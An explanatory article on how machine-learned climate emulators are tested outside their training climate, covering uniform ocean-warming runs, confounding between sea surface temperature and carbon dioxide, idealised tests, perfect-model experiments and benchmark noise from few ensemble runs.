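Each year of observations adds one value to the record, and it will be a long time before any year is 4 K warmer. Modellers can impose such conditions on a trained model today by changing one input and leaving its parameters alone. The model's response is the difference between this run and an unchanged control run. Nobody has observed the altered climate, so modellers can only judge the response by comparing it with predictions from physics.

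The Hamburg developers used a test of this kind to measure their model's climate sensitivity overnight. AIMIP's optional runs follow the same design, with sea surface temperature raised by 2 K or 4 K. The design comes from a project that compares how clouds respond to warming in physics-based models.

### What physics predicts

The prediction for water vapour has the firmest basis. Warmer air can hold more vapour before it condenses, and the relative increase per kelvin is

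L / (R × T²)

where L is the heat needed to evaporate a kilogram of water (2.5 million joules), R is the gas constant for water vapour (461 joules per kilogram per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 280 K, or 7 °C, this gives 6.9 per cent. If relative humidity stays about the same, the actual amount of vapour grows at that rate too. Ullrich and colleagues include a rise of about 7 per cent per kelvin in their proposed checks for learned models, along with a rise of 1 to 2 per cent per kelvin in global rainfall.

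Rainfall increases more slowly because condensing vapour heats the air, and the atmosphere can produce more rain only if it also loses that extra heat. Global rainfall of 2.8 millimetres a day releases about 80 watts per square metre, and an increase of 1 to 2 per cent adds 0.8 to 1.6 watts. The 1 to 2 per cent range applies to warming caused by greenhouse gases, which also slow the loss of heat from the air. If the ocean warms without extra carbon dioxide, rainfall should increase by about 2 per cent or somewhat more.

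Land should warm more than the ocean. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) lists the ways ocean warming reaches the land. Winds carry warmer, moister air inland, that air radiates more heat down to the surface, and the atmosphere higher up also warms.

A simplified calculation for the tropics shows why land warms more than the ocean. A few kilometres up, the air is about equally warm over land and sea, because winds even out the differences. Rising air cools by 9.8 K per kilometre until cloud forms, then more slowly, because condensation releases heat. Suppose cloud forms at 0.5 km over the ocean and at 1.5 km over the drier land. Between those heights, the air over the ocean cools at the slower rate, about 4.0 K per kilometre. If the ocean warms by 4 K, the air contains more vapour and the slower rate drops to about 3.7 K per kilometre,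 so the air at 1.5 km warms by 4.3 K. Below that height, the air over land still cools at 9.8 K per kilometre, so the land surface must also warm by 4.3 K. If the air over land becomes relatively drier and its clouds form 100 metres higher, the land warms by another 0.6 K.

Extra carbon dioxide also quickly cools the stratosphere. In *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) allow about 30 days for stratospheric temperature to settle after the concentration changes. A run that warms the ocean without adding carbon dioxide should lack this direct cooling.

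| Quantity | Expected if the whole ocean warms by 4 K and carbon dioxide stays the same |
|---|---|
| Air just above the ocean | About 4 K warmer |
| Air over land | More than 4 K warmer |
| Water vapour | About 31 per cent more (1.07⁴ = 1.31) |
| Global rainfall | About 8 per cent more, or somewhat above that |
| Stratosphere | None of the direct cooling from carbon dioxide |

The planet should also lose more energy to space as it warms. In the tuned Hamburg model, 4 K of warming would increase the loss by 6.6 watts per square metre. AIMIP's list of requested outputs omits these energy flows, so its runs cannot be used to estimate a network's climate sensitivity.

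### AIMIP's runs with a warmer ocean

Henn and colleagues averaged the difference between the warmed and control runs over the whole simulation, from 1978 to 2024. They compared the networks with GFDL-CM4, which has a run at +4 K but none at +2 K.

NeuralGCM-HRD and DLESyM came fairly close to GFDL-CM4. In both, the air over the ocean warmed about as much as the water, and the land warmed more. The two ArchesWeather models generally warmed, but without the extra warming over land. ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5 warmed too little over the ocean and cooled over land, which Henn and colleagues call implausible. Most of the networks that predict rainfall made the tropical rain belts wetter, as GFDL-CM4 did. This comparison tests where rainfall increases, but not whether the global total stays within its energy limit.

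The three networks that simulated cooling over land were also the three coldest over land in the test decade. The ArchesWeather models had done fairly well in that decade, so the warm-ocean runs exposed a weakness in them that the held-out years had not.

These runs make every ocean 4 K warmer, which is far outside the training data. From 1981 to 2014 the air over the ocean warmed by only about 0.35 K, less than a tenth as much. A strong El Niño can warm parts of the tropical Pacific by 2 or 3 K, but other regions stay near normal or cool at the same time.

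### Missing ocean temperatures over land

How a network handles land in its SST input may also affect the result. SST does not exist over land, but many networks need a number in every grid cell. Developers fill the gaps in different ways, and in most cases the filled values did not rise with the ocean temperature.

| Model | What it uses over land | Raised with the ocean? | Land response |
|---|---|---|---|
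| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | Average SST | No | Warms, but no more than the ocean |
| cBottle-1.3 | A constant 290 K | No | Cools |
| MD-1.5 | Average SST, with a map showing which cells are missing | No | Cools |
| DLESyM | Values interpolated from the ocean to the east and west | Yes | Warms more than the ocean |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Its own predicted land temperature | Does not apply | Cools |
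| NeuralGCM-HRD | Learned values that describe the land surface | Does not apply | Warms more than the ocean |

When land points are filled with a constant temperature, warming the ocean changes the contrast at every coast. In cBottle-1.3, water at 292 K is 2 K warmer than the fill value on the neighbouring land, and 4 K of ocean warming raises that difference to 6 K. The network might respond to this unfamiliar contrast instead of to the warmth of the ocean.

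DLESyM has the opposite problem, because its input map becomes 4 K warmer over land too. A mask makes the network more likely to ignore those land values but does not guarantee it. Some of DLESyM's land warming may come directly from these filled-in values, which would make its agreement with GFDL-CM4 less impressive.

Henn and colleagues point out that the filling method does not necessarily explain the results. ACE2.1-ERA5 cools the land and NeuralGCM-HRD warms it, although neither needs filled values. NeuralGCM's physical equations carry warm air inland, an advantage unrelated to filling. Developers could test the effect of filling with little effort by raising the constant cBottle-1.3 uses as its fill value by 4 K and leaving DLESyM's land values unchanged.

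### Disagreement among the networks at +2 K

*A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* measures how much the networks differ by averaging each network's five runs and calculating the variance between those averages for monthly land temperature. The main comparison covers five networks and leaves out cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5, two of the three networks that simulated cooling over land.

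The variance between the networks was 0.73 K² in the training period, 0.69 K² in the test decade and 1.42 K² in the +2 K runs. The typical difference from the group average therefore grew from about 0.85 K in the training period to 1.2 K in the +2 K runs. The networks also disagreed more about moisture in the lower atmosphere, where the variance rose from 0.54 to 0.92 mm².

These figures include some random weather, because an average of five runs still contains a fifth of the internal variability. Removing it with the study's formula leaves temperature figures of about 0.26 K² in the training period and 0.90 K² at +2 K, so the underlying disagreement more than tripled.

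One network, most likely ACE2.1-ERA5, may account for much of this increase. The uncertainty ranges, which allow for leaving out any single model, overlap slightly, at 0.64 to 0.82 K² in the training period and 0.78 to 1.70 K² at +2 K. The variance between ACE2.1-ERA5's own five runs, which differ only in their starting dates, rose from 2.15 to 3.93 K² in the warmer climate.

Five physics-based models had a variance of 2.18 K² over the training period, more than the networks had at +2 K. The networks probably agreed closely at first because they had all learned the same seasonal cycle from ERA5. Their agreement was therefore a poor guide to how much they would differ in a warmer climate.

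### Holding carbon dioxide constant

The AIMIP networks have no input for carbon dioxide, so Baxter and colleagues used the older ACE2-ERA5, which does. They ran it 37 times with the observed SST and the observed rise in carbon dioxide. They repeated all 37 runs with carbon dioxide fixed at its average over the training years, roughly 340 parts per million, about the level of the early 1980s. If the network had learned that a warmer ocean warms the land, much of the land warming should have remained in the second set.

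None of it did, whereas physics-based models kept two thirds of theirs in a similar experiment.

| Trend, 1981 to 2014 | Share that physics-based models keep | Share that ACE2-ERA5 keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Land temperature | 67% | Almost none |
| Temperature high in the tropical atmosphere | Most | Almost none |
| Index of summer winds over the North Atlantic and Europe | 31% | 31% |
| Strength of the same wind pattern | 69% | 68% |

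The two experiments differ slightly because the physics-based runs also held other outside influences, such as air pollution, at pre-industrial levels. This makes the contrast in land temperature more striking, because the physics-based models still produced most of the warming with more of these influences held fixed.

The wind results show that ACE2-ERA5 does not link every trend to carbon dioxide. For summer winds over Europe, the ocean and other influences contribute to its trend in almost the same proportions as in the physics-based models, although both produce too weak a trend. A developer therefore cannot infer from a result for one variable whether a network has the causes right for another.

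### Why correlated inputs mislead a network

Suppose that land temperature depends on both inputs:

land temperature = a × SST + c × carbon dioxide + noise

Ocean temperature and carbon dioxide both rose over the training years, so a fit can estimate their combined effect much better than it can estimate the coefficients a and c separately. If ρ is the correlation between the two inputs, the variance of the estimate of a is 1 / (1 − ρ²) times as large as it would be if the inputs were uncorrelated. A correlation of 0.95 makes it about 10 times as large, and a correlation of 0.99 about 50 times. El Niño years help separate the two inputs, but they mainly show how land responds to a warm tropical Pacific, not to warming of the whole ocean.

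If a network misestimates the effect of either ocean temperature or carbon dioxide, it must make an opposite error in the other to fit the record. Suppose land warmed by 2 K for each degree of ocean warming, and a network attributes 2.5 K of warming to the carbon dioxide that rose at the same time. It must then attribute −0.5 K to each degree of ocean warming. The errors cancel in every training year, but if the ocean warms by 4 K and carbon dioxide stays the same, the network will predict that the land cools by 2 K.

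ACE2-SHiELD cools the land when the ocean warms uniformly. It was trained on output from a physics-based model instead of ERA5, so errors in ERA5 cannot be the cause. Clark and colleagues attribute the cooling to the correlation between SST and carbon dioxide in the training data.

Carbon dioxide also indicates the year more reliably than sea surface temperature does. Yermakov and colleagues note that the trend in sea surface temperature is small compared with its seasonal and year-to-year changes.

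But removing carbon dioxide did not make ACE2.1-ERA5 learn the effect of the ocean. Yermakov and colleagues tried to correct this in a related network by randomly hiding up to 20 of its 44 inputs during training, so that it could not depend heavily on any one of them. They also expressed temperatures as differences from the global average surface temperature. Hiding inputs, with everything else unchanged, reduced the error in the 2015 to 2024 warming trend from −0.28 to −0.18 K per decade. The network still warmed too slowly, and its total moisture drifted further from ERA5.

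The developers already knew AIMIP's results for the test decade, so a run with a warmer ocean would be a fresher test of their method.

The correlation with carbon dioxide also cannot directly explain why three AIMIP networks predicted cooling over land, since none of them received carbon dioxide as an input. They may extrapolate badly when given sea surface temperature maps unlike any in their training data.

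### Idealised tests

Some simplified atmospheres have known solutions, so modellers can check a response without relying on a full climate model. In a standard test, the atmosphere starts the same at every longitude, with a jet stream and a temperature contrast between equator and pole. The modeller adds a small disturbance, which should grow into a chain of high- and low-pressure systems over several days. Developers of physics-based models use this test because the same process produces much of the weather outside the tropics.

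In 2024 Ullrich and colleagues ran a version of the test on SFNO, a weather network with the same basic design as the ACE models. After five days it had produced a realistic growing wave and remained stable. But the outlines of continents and mountains had appeared in the wind, temperature and moisture, although the starting state contained neither. SFNO had been trained only on data from the real Earth, so its parameters included the effects of geography. The test showed that the network could produce a storm from an unfamiliar starting state but could not simulate a planet without continents.

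Ullrich and colleagues also suggest changing the air at a single grid point and watching how far the effect spreads. A pressure disturbance cannot travel faster than sound, which covers about 7,300 km in six hours. If one six-hour step changes the weather on the opposite side of the Earth, 20,000 km away, the network's response is physically impossible. Physics-based models rarely need this test because their equations pass information between neighbouring grid cells, whereas a network can combine information from the whole globe in a single step.

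Other checks are simpler, such as whether the amount of water vapour ever becomes negative. Passing such a check means little if the developers built that requirement into the model. ACE models, for example, correct negative moisture and conserve the total mass of dry air at every step.

In 2024, Hakim and Masanam ran four idealised tests on Pangu-Weather, keeping the real geography. They added steady heating in the tropics, started a storm over the Pacific, disturbed the balance between wind and pressure, and set up conditions for an Atlantic hurricane. The network behaved as theory predicts, and they concluded that it had probably learned some physical principles.

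Pangu-Weather was one of the networks whose forecasts Rackow and colleagues found much too cold in the climate of 2049. A network can have learned how winds respond to a disturbance over a few days and still be wrong about a warmer climate, so idealised weather tests cannot replace runs with changed forcing.

### How much weight the tests deserve

The experiment warms the ocean by 4 K everywhere while keeping carbon dioxide and sea ice the same. This wouldn't happen in a real ocean, but it deliberately separates influences that have always changed together. Beucler and colleagues argue that a climate model must allow each forcing to vary independently and must be tested outside its training range. The separation could also matter in practice, because if people cooled the planet by reflecting sunlight, the ocean could cool while carbon dioxide stayed high.

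The size of the warming is a more serious problem, since a network may fail at +4 K only because it cannot extrapolate that far. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) uses a milder test for an ocean emulator, with conditions from the mid-Holocene, about 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's orbit gave the seasons a different distribution of sunlight. Those conditions are new to the emulator but within the range of its training data. Atmosphere modellers could similarly raise SST by only 0.5 K. If a network then cooled the land, extrapolation would be a much less plausible explanation.

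Henn and colleagues caution that the warmed runs may not show how useful a model is near the present climate. That caution is reasonable for seasonal forecasts, which start from today's atmosphere and cover a few months. It is less convincing for long-term trends, because the three networks that cooled the land had already underestimated the observed warming after 2014.

Errors in physics-based models also affect any test that uses them as the standard. Ullrich and colleagues warn that when a learned model disagrees with physics-based models, the physics-based models may be wrong. For example, a network that simulates slower warming in the upper tropical atmosphere than they do might be right. AIMIP compares networks with only one physics-based model, GFDL-CM4, so small differences from it should not count against a network.

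Land cooling under a much warmer ocean goes against what basic physics and climate models lead us to expect, and in the observed record the land warmed along with the ocean. This kind of test is most reliable for the direction of a response and for quantities with a simple physical basis, such as water vapour. It is much less reliable for the exact amount of land warming or for changes in cloud, because physics-based models disagree on these.

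Developers can also train a network to pass these tests. Clark and colleagues did so by adding physics-based simulations to the training data, in which sea surface temperature and carbon dioxide vary separately. AIMIP's rules do not allow such training data, and passing after such training would show only that the network agrees with the physics-based model that produced the simulations.

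## Testing on simulated climates where the right answer is known

A perfect-model test puts a physics-based model in the place of the Earth, so modellers know the right answer even for a climate that nobody has observed. The name does not mean that the physics-based model is free of errors. Its output simply counts as the truth for the length of the test, which has four steps:

1. A modeller chooses a physics-based model as the reference and runs it under several scenarios, such as different levels of carbon dioxide.
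2. The modeller trains a network on some of these runs and keeps at least one scenario back.
3. The network simulates the withheld scenario, given a starting state and the forcing.
4. The modeller compares the result with the reference model's own run of that scenario.

Modellers can use the reference model to simulate climates far warmer than today's, and they can change one forcing while holding the others fixed. They can also repeat a scenario from slightly different starting states to get new outcomes for the same years, which the real atmosphere cannot provide.

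Repeated runs also show how small an error it is reasonable to expect. Suppose a ten-year average differs between runs of the reference model by a typical amount s, purely because of internal variability. A flawless emulator would then still miss the reference by about

s × √(1/N + 1/M)

where N is the number of reference runs and M the number of emulator runs. With one run of each, this noise floor is 1.41s, and with five of each it is 0.63s. An emulator whose error is near the floor agrees with the reference model about as well as the reference model agrees with itself.

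Long simulations can reveal faults that the observed record is too short to show. Beucler and colleagues describe SamudrACE, which couples an ACE2 atmosphere to a machine-learned ocean model and emulates the physics-based model CM4. In five 200-year runs, its El Niños were realistically strong, but their three-year cycle was more pronounced than in CM4.

### Early tests on convection and local temperature

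Physics-based models use approximate formulas to represent some processes, including convection, the rise of warm, moist air that produces many clouds. In *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection*, O'Gorman and Dwyer (2018) trained a random forest to imitate one of these formulas. They then replaced the formula with the random forest in a simplified atmosphere model with no land, ice or seasons. Their control climate averaged 288 K (15 °C), and their warm climate averaged 295 K.

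In the control climate, the replacement ran stably and reproduced both average and extreme rainfall. But when trained only on the control climate, it did not capture the change to the warm one, because nothing in the control climate resembled the warm climate's tropics. Training on both climates solved the problem. Training on the warm climate alone also worked, because its middle latitudes had air like that in the control climate's tropics.

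A random forest predicts averages of its training examples, so it can't produce much stronger convection than those examples contain. A neural network has no such limit and might extrapolate better or worse. The experiment still suggests that a colder climate is an easier test than a warmer one.

Another early example is statistical downscaling, which uses past observations to correct the output of a coarse climate model and add local detail. This assumes that the same correction will work in future. Lanzante, Dixon and colleagues (2018), in *Some Pitfalls in Statistical Downscaling of Future Climate*, tested that assumption on daily maximum temperatures in the United States. They treated the output of a global model with a 25-kilometre grid as the observations, and averaged it to about 200 kilometres to stand in for the coarse model's output. They fitted the corrections to 1979–2008 and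 applied them to 2086–2095 under high emissions.

The method, quantile mapping, matches values by rank, so the hottest coarse value corresponds to the hottest local one, and so on. Lanzante and colleagues compared a version that used raw temperatures with one that first subtracted the coarse model's normal temperature for the time of year. Averaged over the country, the two versions had nearly the same error in the historical period. In the future period, the raw version was clearly worse, especially in summer.

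The raw version failed, for example, at an inland site in southern Florida. The coarse grid cell there covered both land and sea, so its July temperatures were lower and less variable than the site's. By the end of the century, both sets of temperatures had risen by about 5 K, and most of the coarse values were higher than any in the training data. The raw version fell back on a simple rule for values beyond its range, which made the site far too hot, while the other version did well. Tests on the historical period alone would have given almost no reason to prefer one version to the other.

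Lanzante and colleagues cite a 2016 test in which one downscaling method removed about half of the coarse model's temperature error in the historical period but 30 to 40 per cent in the future period. Developers usually test on withheld historical years, which would have revealed little of this decline because those years differ much less from the training data than the 2090s do.

### Separating ocean temperature from carbon dioxide

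The ACE emulators of SHiELD show how researchers can use a perfect-model test to find a fault and then check a remedy. ACE2-SHiELD was trained on prescribed-ocean runs covering 1940 to 2020. ACE2-SOM was trained on runs of SHiELD coupled to a slab ocean, a layer of water that stores heat but has no currents, in steady climates with one, two and four times the carbon dioxide of 1997. In both training sets, carbon dioxide was higher when the ocean was warmer.

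Both emulators did well on withheld cases that preserved this link. ACE2-SOM, for example, reproduced a climate with three times the carbon dioxide, which lies between two of its training climates. According to Beucler and colleagues, it also matched the frequency of extreme rainfall better than SHiELD did when run on a coarser grid of about 400 kilometres.

The models failed when carbon dioxide and sea surface temperature (SST) no longer changed together. Clark and colleagues gave ACE2-SHiELD the observed SST but held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level, and its simulated climate warmed by only about 0.3 K between 1980 and 2020, much less than in SHiELD. ACE2-SOM failed in the opposite situation, when carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled over a cool ocean. Its lower atmosphere reached the temperature of the final, much warmer climate within about 90 days, although the ocean had hardly begun to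 warm and there was no physical source for the heat.

A modeller can also isolate the effect of carbon dioxide by freezing the weather at one moment and using the reference model's radiation code to calculate the heat flows with two different amounts of the gas. Beucler and colleagues report that ACE2-SOM's surface heat flows responded differently from SHiELD's in this comparison.

To supply the missing information, Clark and colleagues ran SHiELD nine more times, for five years each. In every run the whole ocean warmed by 1 K a year on top of its usual seasonal cycle. Every 30 days they set a new carbon dioxide concentration:

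concentration = X₀ × 2ⁿ

Clark and colleagues set the carbon dioxide concentration to X₀ × 2ⁿ, with n drawn at random between −2 and 2. They randomised the exponent because each doubling of carbon dioxide has roughly the same warming effect. The central value X₀ was one, two or four times the 1997 level of 363 parts per million, with three runs for each. Across the nine runs, the concentration could range from about 91 to 5,800 parts per million. The draws did not depend on the ocean, so a network could not use the concentration to guess the sea surface temperature.

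The developers trained a new emulator, ACE2S-SHiELD+, on 90 simulated years, about a quarter fewer than either predecessor used. Thirty of those years came from a historical run, 30 from the steady climates and 30 from six of the nine new runs. From each of the other three new runs, they used one year for validation and kept four for testing. They also trained a comparison version on 90 years that included none of the new runs. For both versions, they chose the final network by its errors in five-year simulations of the steady climates, so the withheld cases did not influence the choice.

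| Withheld case | Trained without the new runs | Trained with the new runs |
|---|---|---|
| Observed ocean, carbon dioxide fixed at the 1979 level | Reasonable, but with too cold a stratosphere | Close to SHiELD |
| Ocean 4 K warmer, carbon dioxide unchanged | Better than ACE2-SHiELD, but still inaccurate | Typical error of 0.22 K in the warming pattern |
| A new random sequence of carbon dioxide | Larger errors, and the stratosphere reacts almost instantly | Close to SHiELD |
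| Carbon dioxide suddenly quadrupled | Reacts too fast and does not reach the right final climate | Close to SHiELD over ten years |

The figure of 0.22 K comes from comparing two maps of warming, one from the emulator and one from SHiELD, each averaged over 2012 to 2020. ACE2-SHiELD had cooled the land in the same experiment. Some of the 0.22 K may be due to chance, because each map is the difference between two nine-year averages. If annual temperatures at one place typically varied by 0.2 K between runs with the same ocean, internal variability alone would make the maps differ by about 0.13 K.

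For the sudden quadrupling, Clark and colleagues started 36 simulations a month apart and ran each for 90 days, so that averaging them would remove most of the weather. SHiELD's stratosphere cooled from about 222.5 K to 215 K in roughly 60 days while the lower atmosphere warmed slowly, and the new emulator did the same. The emulator also reproduced a decrease in the sunlight reflected over the oceans, which in SHiELD comes mainly from a loss of cloud, even though it has no cloud variable. In a separate ten-year run, it moved towards the new steady climate as SHiELD did, while the comparison version had not reached that climate by the end of its run.

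The developers also tried forcing the emulators to conserve energy. This slowed the response of the versions trained without the new runs, but not enough, and it made little difference to the versions trained with them. Nearly all of the improvement came from the additional data.

The withheld cases were not in the training data, but they were not far outside it. The new training runs included oceans up to 5 K warmer than normal, with both high and low carbon dioxide. That range covers a 4 K warmer ocean under present-day carbon dioxide, although the emulator had not seen the observed ocean's year-to-year changes, such as El Niños, in that setting. Beucler and colleagues argue more generally that training data must span the combinations of forcing in which an emulator will operate. The experiment shows that an emulator can learn the separate effects of ocean warming and carbon dioxide from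 suitable data, but not that it could handle an ocean 8 K warmer, or changes in methane and air pollution, which it does not take as inputs.

In a longer test, the new emulator ran for 1,000 years in each of four steady climates. Three runs stayed stable, but in year 506 of the fourth, the stratospheric winds fluctuated and nearly all the water in the stratosphere disappeared within a year. The global average near-surface temperature then rose by 1.6 K in about eight years, although no forcing had changed. Clark and colleagues do not know the cause, but further tests suggest that neither the new training data nor the energy rule was mainly responsible.

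One such shift occurred after about 3,500 simulated years. At that rate, a ten-year run would have roughly a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one, so short tests would almost certainly miss it. The rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single event. Even so, it implies about two shifts in a hundred 70-year runs, so anyone who used the emulator for that many runs would have to check for them.

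Developers cannot apply the same remedy to a network trained only on ERA5, because there are no observations in which the ocean and carbon dioxide vary independently. Simulated climates could still help explain why the AIMIP networks responded so differently to a warmer ocean. Clark and colleagues suggest that the networks' designs may matter, and that a simulated climate with a known answer would allow a cleaner test. If developers trained several designs on the same simulated history, differences in their responses could not come from the data.

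### ClimateBench and the number of runs

Some emulators predict annual averages directly from emissions, without simulating the weather. ClimateBench, a benchmark from 2022, tests them on output from the Norwegian climate model NorESM2-LM. Developers train on six scenarios totaling 753 simulated years and predict the years 2080 to 2100 of a seventh, SSP2-4.5. The training data include pathways with higher and lower emissions than SSP2-4.5, so the test mostly requires interpolation.

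Lütjens, Ferrari and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of internal variability on benchmarking deep learning climate emulators*, entered a much older method called linear pattern scaling. It fits two straight lines:

global temperature = a + b × total carbon dioxide emitted so far

local value = c + d × global temperature

The second line has separate values of c and d for each grid cell. An earlier entry of this method used the withheld scenario's global temperature as an input. This leakage made the comparison unfair, and later papers named neural networks as the best performers. The new version used only carbon dioxide emissions as input.

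It had the lowest error of all the entries for local temperature, rainfall and heavy rainfall. Its rainfall error was 1.87 on the benchmark's scale, compared with 2.19 for ClimaX, a network with 108 million parameters. ClimaX did better on the difference between day and night temperatures, which depends strongly on air pollution. The temperature result was not surprising, since local warming is nearly proportional to global warming. But rainfall responds less simply, so a flexible network should have had an advantage there.

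Lütjens and colleagues suspected internal variability. ClimateBench averages only three runs per scenario, and around Greenland and Iceland this average can still vary by up to 1.5 °C from year to year. They therefore used the Hamburg model, MPI-ESM1.2-LR, which has 50 runs per scenario. They trained the linear method and a neural network on the average of a few randomly chosen runs, then scored both on the average of all 50 runs of the withheld scenario. They repeated this with different selections and increasing numbers of runs.

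With three training runs, the linear method was better than the network for rainfall. The two were equal at about six runs, and the network was better with more than six. For temperature, the linear method was better regardless of the number of runs. Even with three runs, the network was better for rainfall with some selections of runs, so a different selection might have reversed the ranking in ClimateBench.

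The reason is a trade-off between two kinds of error. If a method learns from the average of n runs, its expected squared error is roughly

bias² + V/n

The bias is the error that remains however many runs there are, for instance because a straight line cannot fit a curve. V measures how strongly the fit follows the noise in a single run. A linear method has a larger bias and a smaller V than a flexible network. The next table uses invented values, in which the linear method has a squared bias of 2 and a V of 2, and the network has a squared bias of 1 and a V of 8.

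| Runs averaged | Error of linear method | Error of network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 9.00 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 3.67 |
| 6 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 50 | 2.04 | 1.16 |

Lütjens and colleagues checked this explanation with a simple artificial climate whose forced response they knew exactly. Their networks learned the slow fluctuations, which are easy to mistake for a forced trend, but not the rapid ones. This happened despite separate validation data and standard precautions against overfitting.

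With all 50 runs, the network's error for rainfall was 0.0748 millimetres a day, only 5 per cent lower than the linear method's 0.0785. Lütjens and colleagues had also stopped training the network when its error on the test scenario stopped improving, so the test data influenced the result in its favour. The linear method's better result on temperature is more convincing because it came despite that advantage.

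The historical record is a single run, so it corresponds to the first row of the table. The comparison does not carry over directly to networks trained on six-hour steps, which have far more examples. But it is a good reason to compare any network's long-term trends with a simple linear baseline, and to distrust a small lead over it when the score comes from only a few runs.

### Leaving out one climate model at a time

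Other researchers combine many climate models with observations to narrow the range of projected warming. They cannot check the result against the future, so they test the method by treating each climate model's simulation in turn as the real Earth. Immorlano, Eyring and colleagues (2023), in *Transferring climate change physical knowledge*, did this with 22 models. They trained a separate network for each model and each of three emissions scenarios, using the model's simulation of 1850 to 2098. Each network turns one number per year, which combines greenhouse gases and air pollution, into a temperature map.

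They excluded one climate model and took the networks trained on the other 21. They trained these networks further on the excluded model's temperatures up to 2022, as if those were observations, and used them to predict the rest of the century. They then compared the average prediction with the excluded model's own simulation for 2081 to 2098, and repeated the procedure for every model. Under SSP2-4.5, the predicted global temperature was off by 0.28 °C on average.

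In the real application, Immorlano and colleagues trained the networks further on observed temperatures instead. The networks then projected warming of 2.61 °C by 2098 relative to 1850–1900, with a 90 per cent range from 2.36 to 3.03 °C. The original climate models ranged from 2.28 to 4.13 °C.

That range looks too narrow given the test results. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an average miss of 0.28 °C implies a 90 per cent range about 1.2 °C wide, but the published range is only 0.67 °C wide. The test was also easier than the real application in one respect, because the networks could learn from 173 years of the missing model's history rather than 44 years of observations (1979 to 2022).

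Modelling centres borrow code from one another, which can make such a test even easier. For example, ACCESS-CM2, KACE-1-0-G and UKESM1-0-LL all use the same atmosphere model, so if a researcher leaves out only ACCESS-CM2, two closely related models remain in the training data. Immorlano and colleagues therefore repeated the test after also removing every model that shared an atmosphere model with the one left out, and the results stayed about the same. This is reassuring about shared atmosphere code, but they did not account for shared ocean or land code.

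Models with no code in common can also make the same mistakes, because their developers rely on similar approximations. If the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.3, the average error of 22 models would be as uncertain as that of three independent ones. An error common to all 22 would not show up in the test, because each stand-in for the Earth would contain it too.

The tropical Pacific may be such a case. Most climate models simulate more warming in the central and eastern equatorial Pacific than in the west, but observations since the mid-20th century show the opposite. Immorlano and colleagues cite evidence that the observed change lies outside the range the models simulate. They also caution that correcting a model's errors in the historical period does not necessarily correct its projections.

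### Fidelity to a model and fidelity to the Earth

Beucler and colleagues point out that an emulator's success shows fidelity to the reference model, not to the Earth, and the same limit applies to all these tests. For example, SHiELD's atmosphere gains 1.13 watts per square metre that its known energy flows do not explain. Clark and colleagues built the same surplus into their emulator's energy rule so that it would behave like SHiELD, although an accurate model of the Earth should not have it.

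A failure on a simulated climate is easier to apply to the real world than a success. If a type of network cannot learn a simulated climate's response from complete data free of measurement error, there is little reason to expect it to learn the Earth's response from a single observed history. A success shows that the network can learn such a response when its training data contain the necessary information, and ERA5 may not contain it.

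The reference models differ widely in equilibrium climate sensitivity, which ranges from 1.8 to 5.6 °C in the latest generation that Immorlano and colleagues describe. Flawless emulators of the least and most sensitive models would both pass a perfect-model test, but at most one could be right about the Earth.
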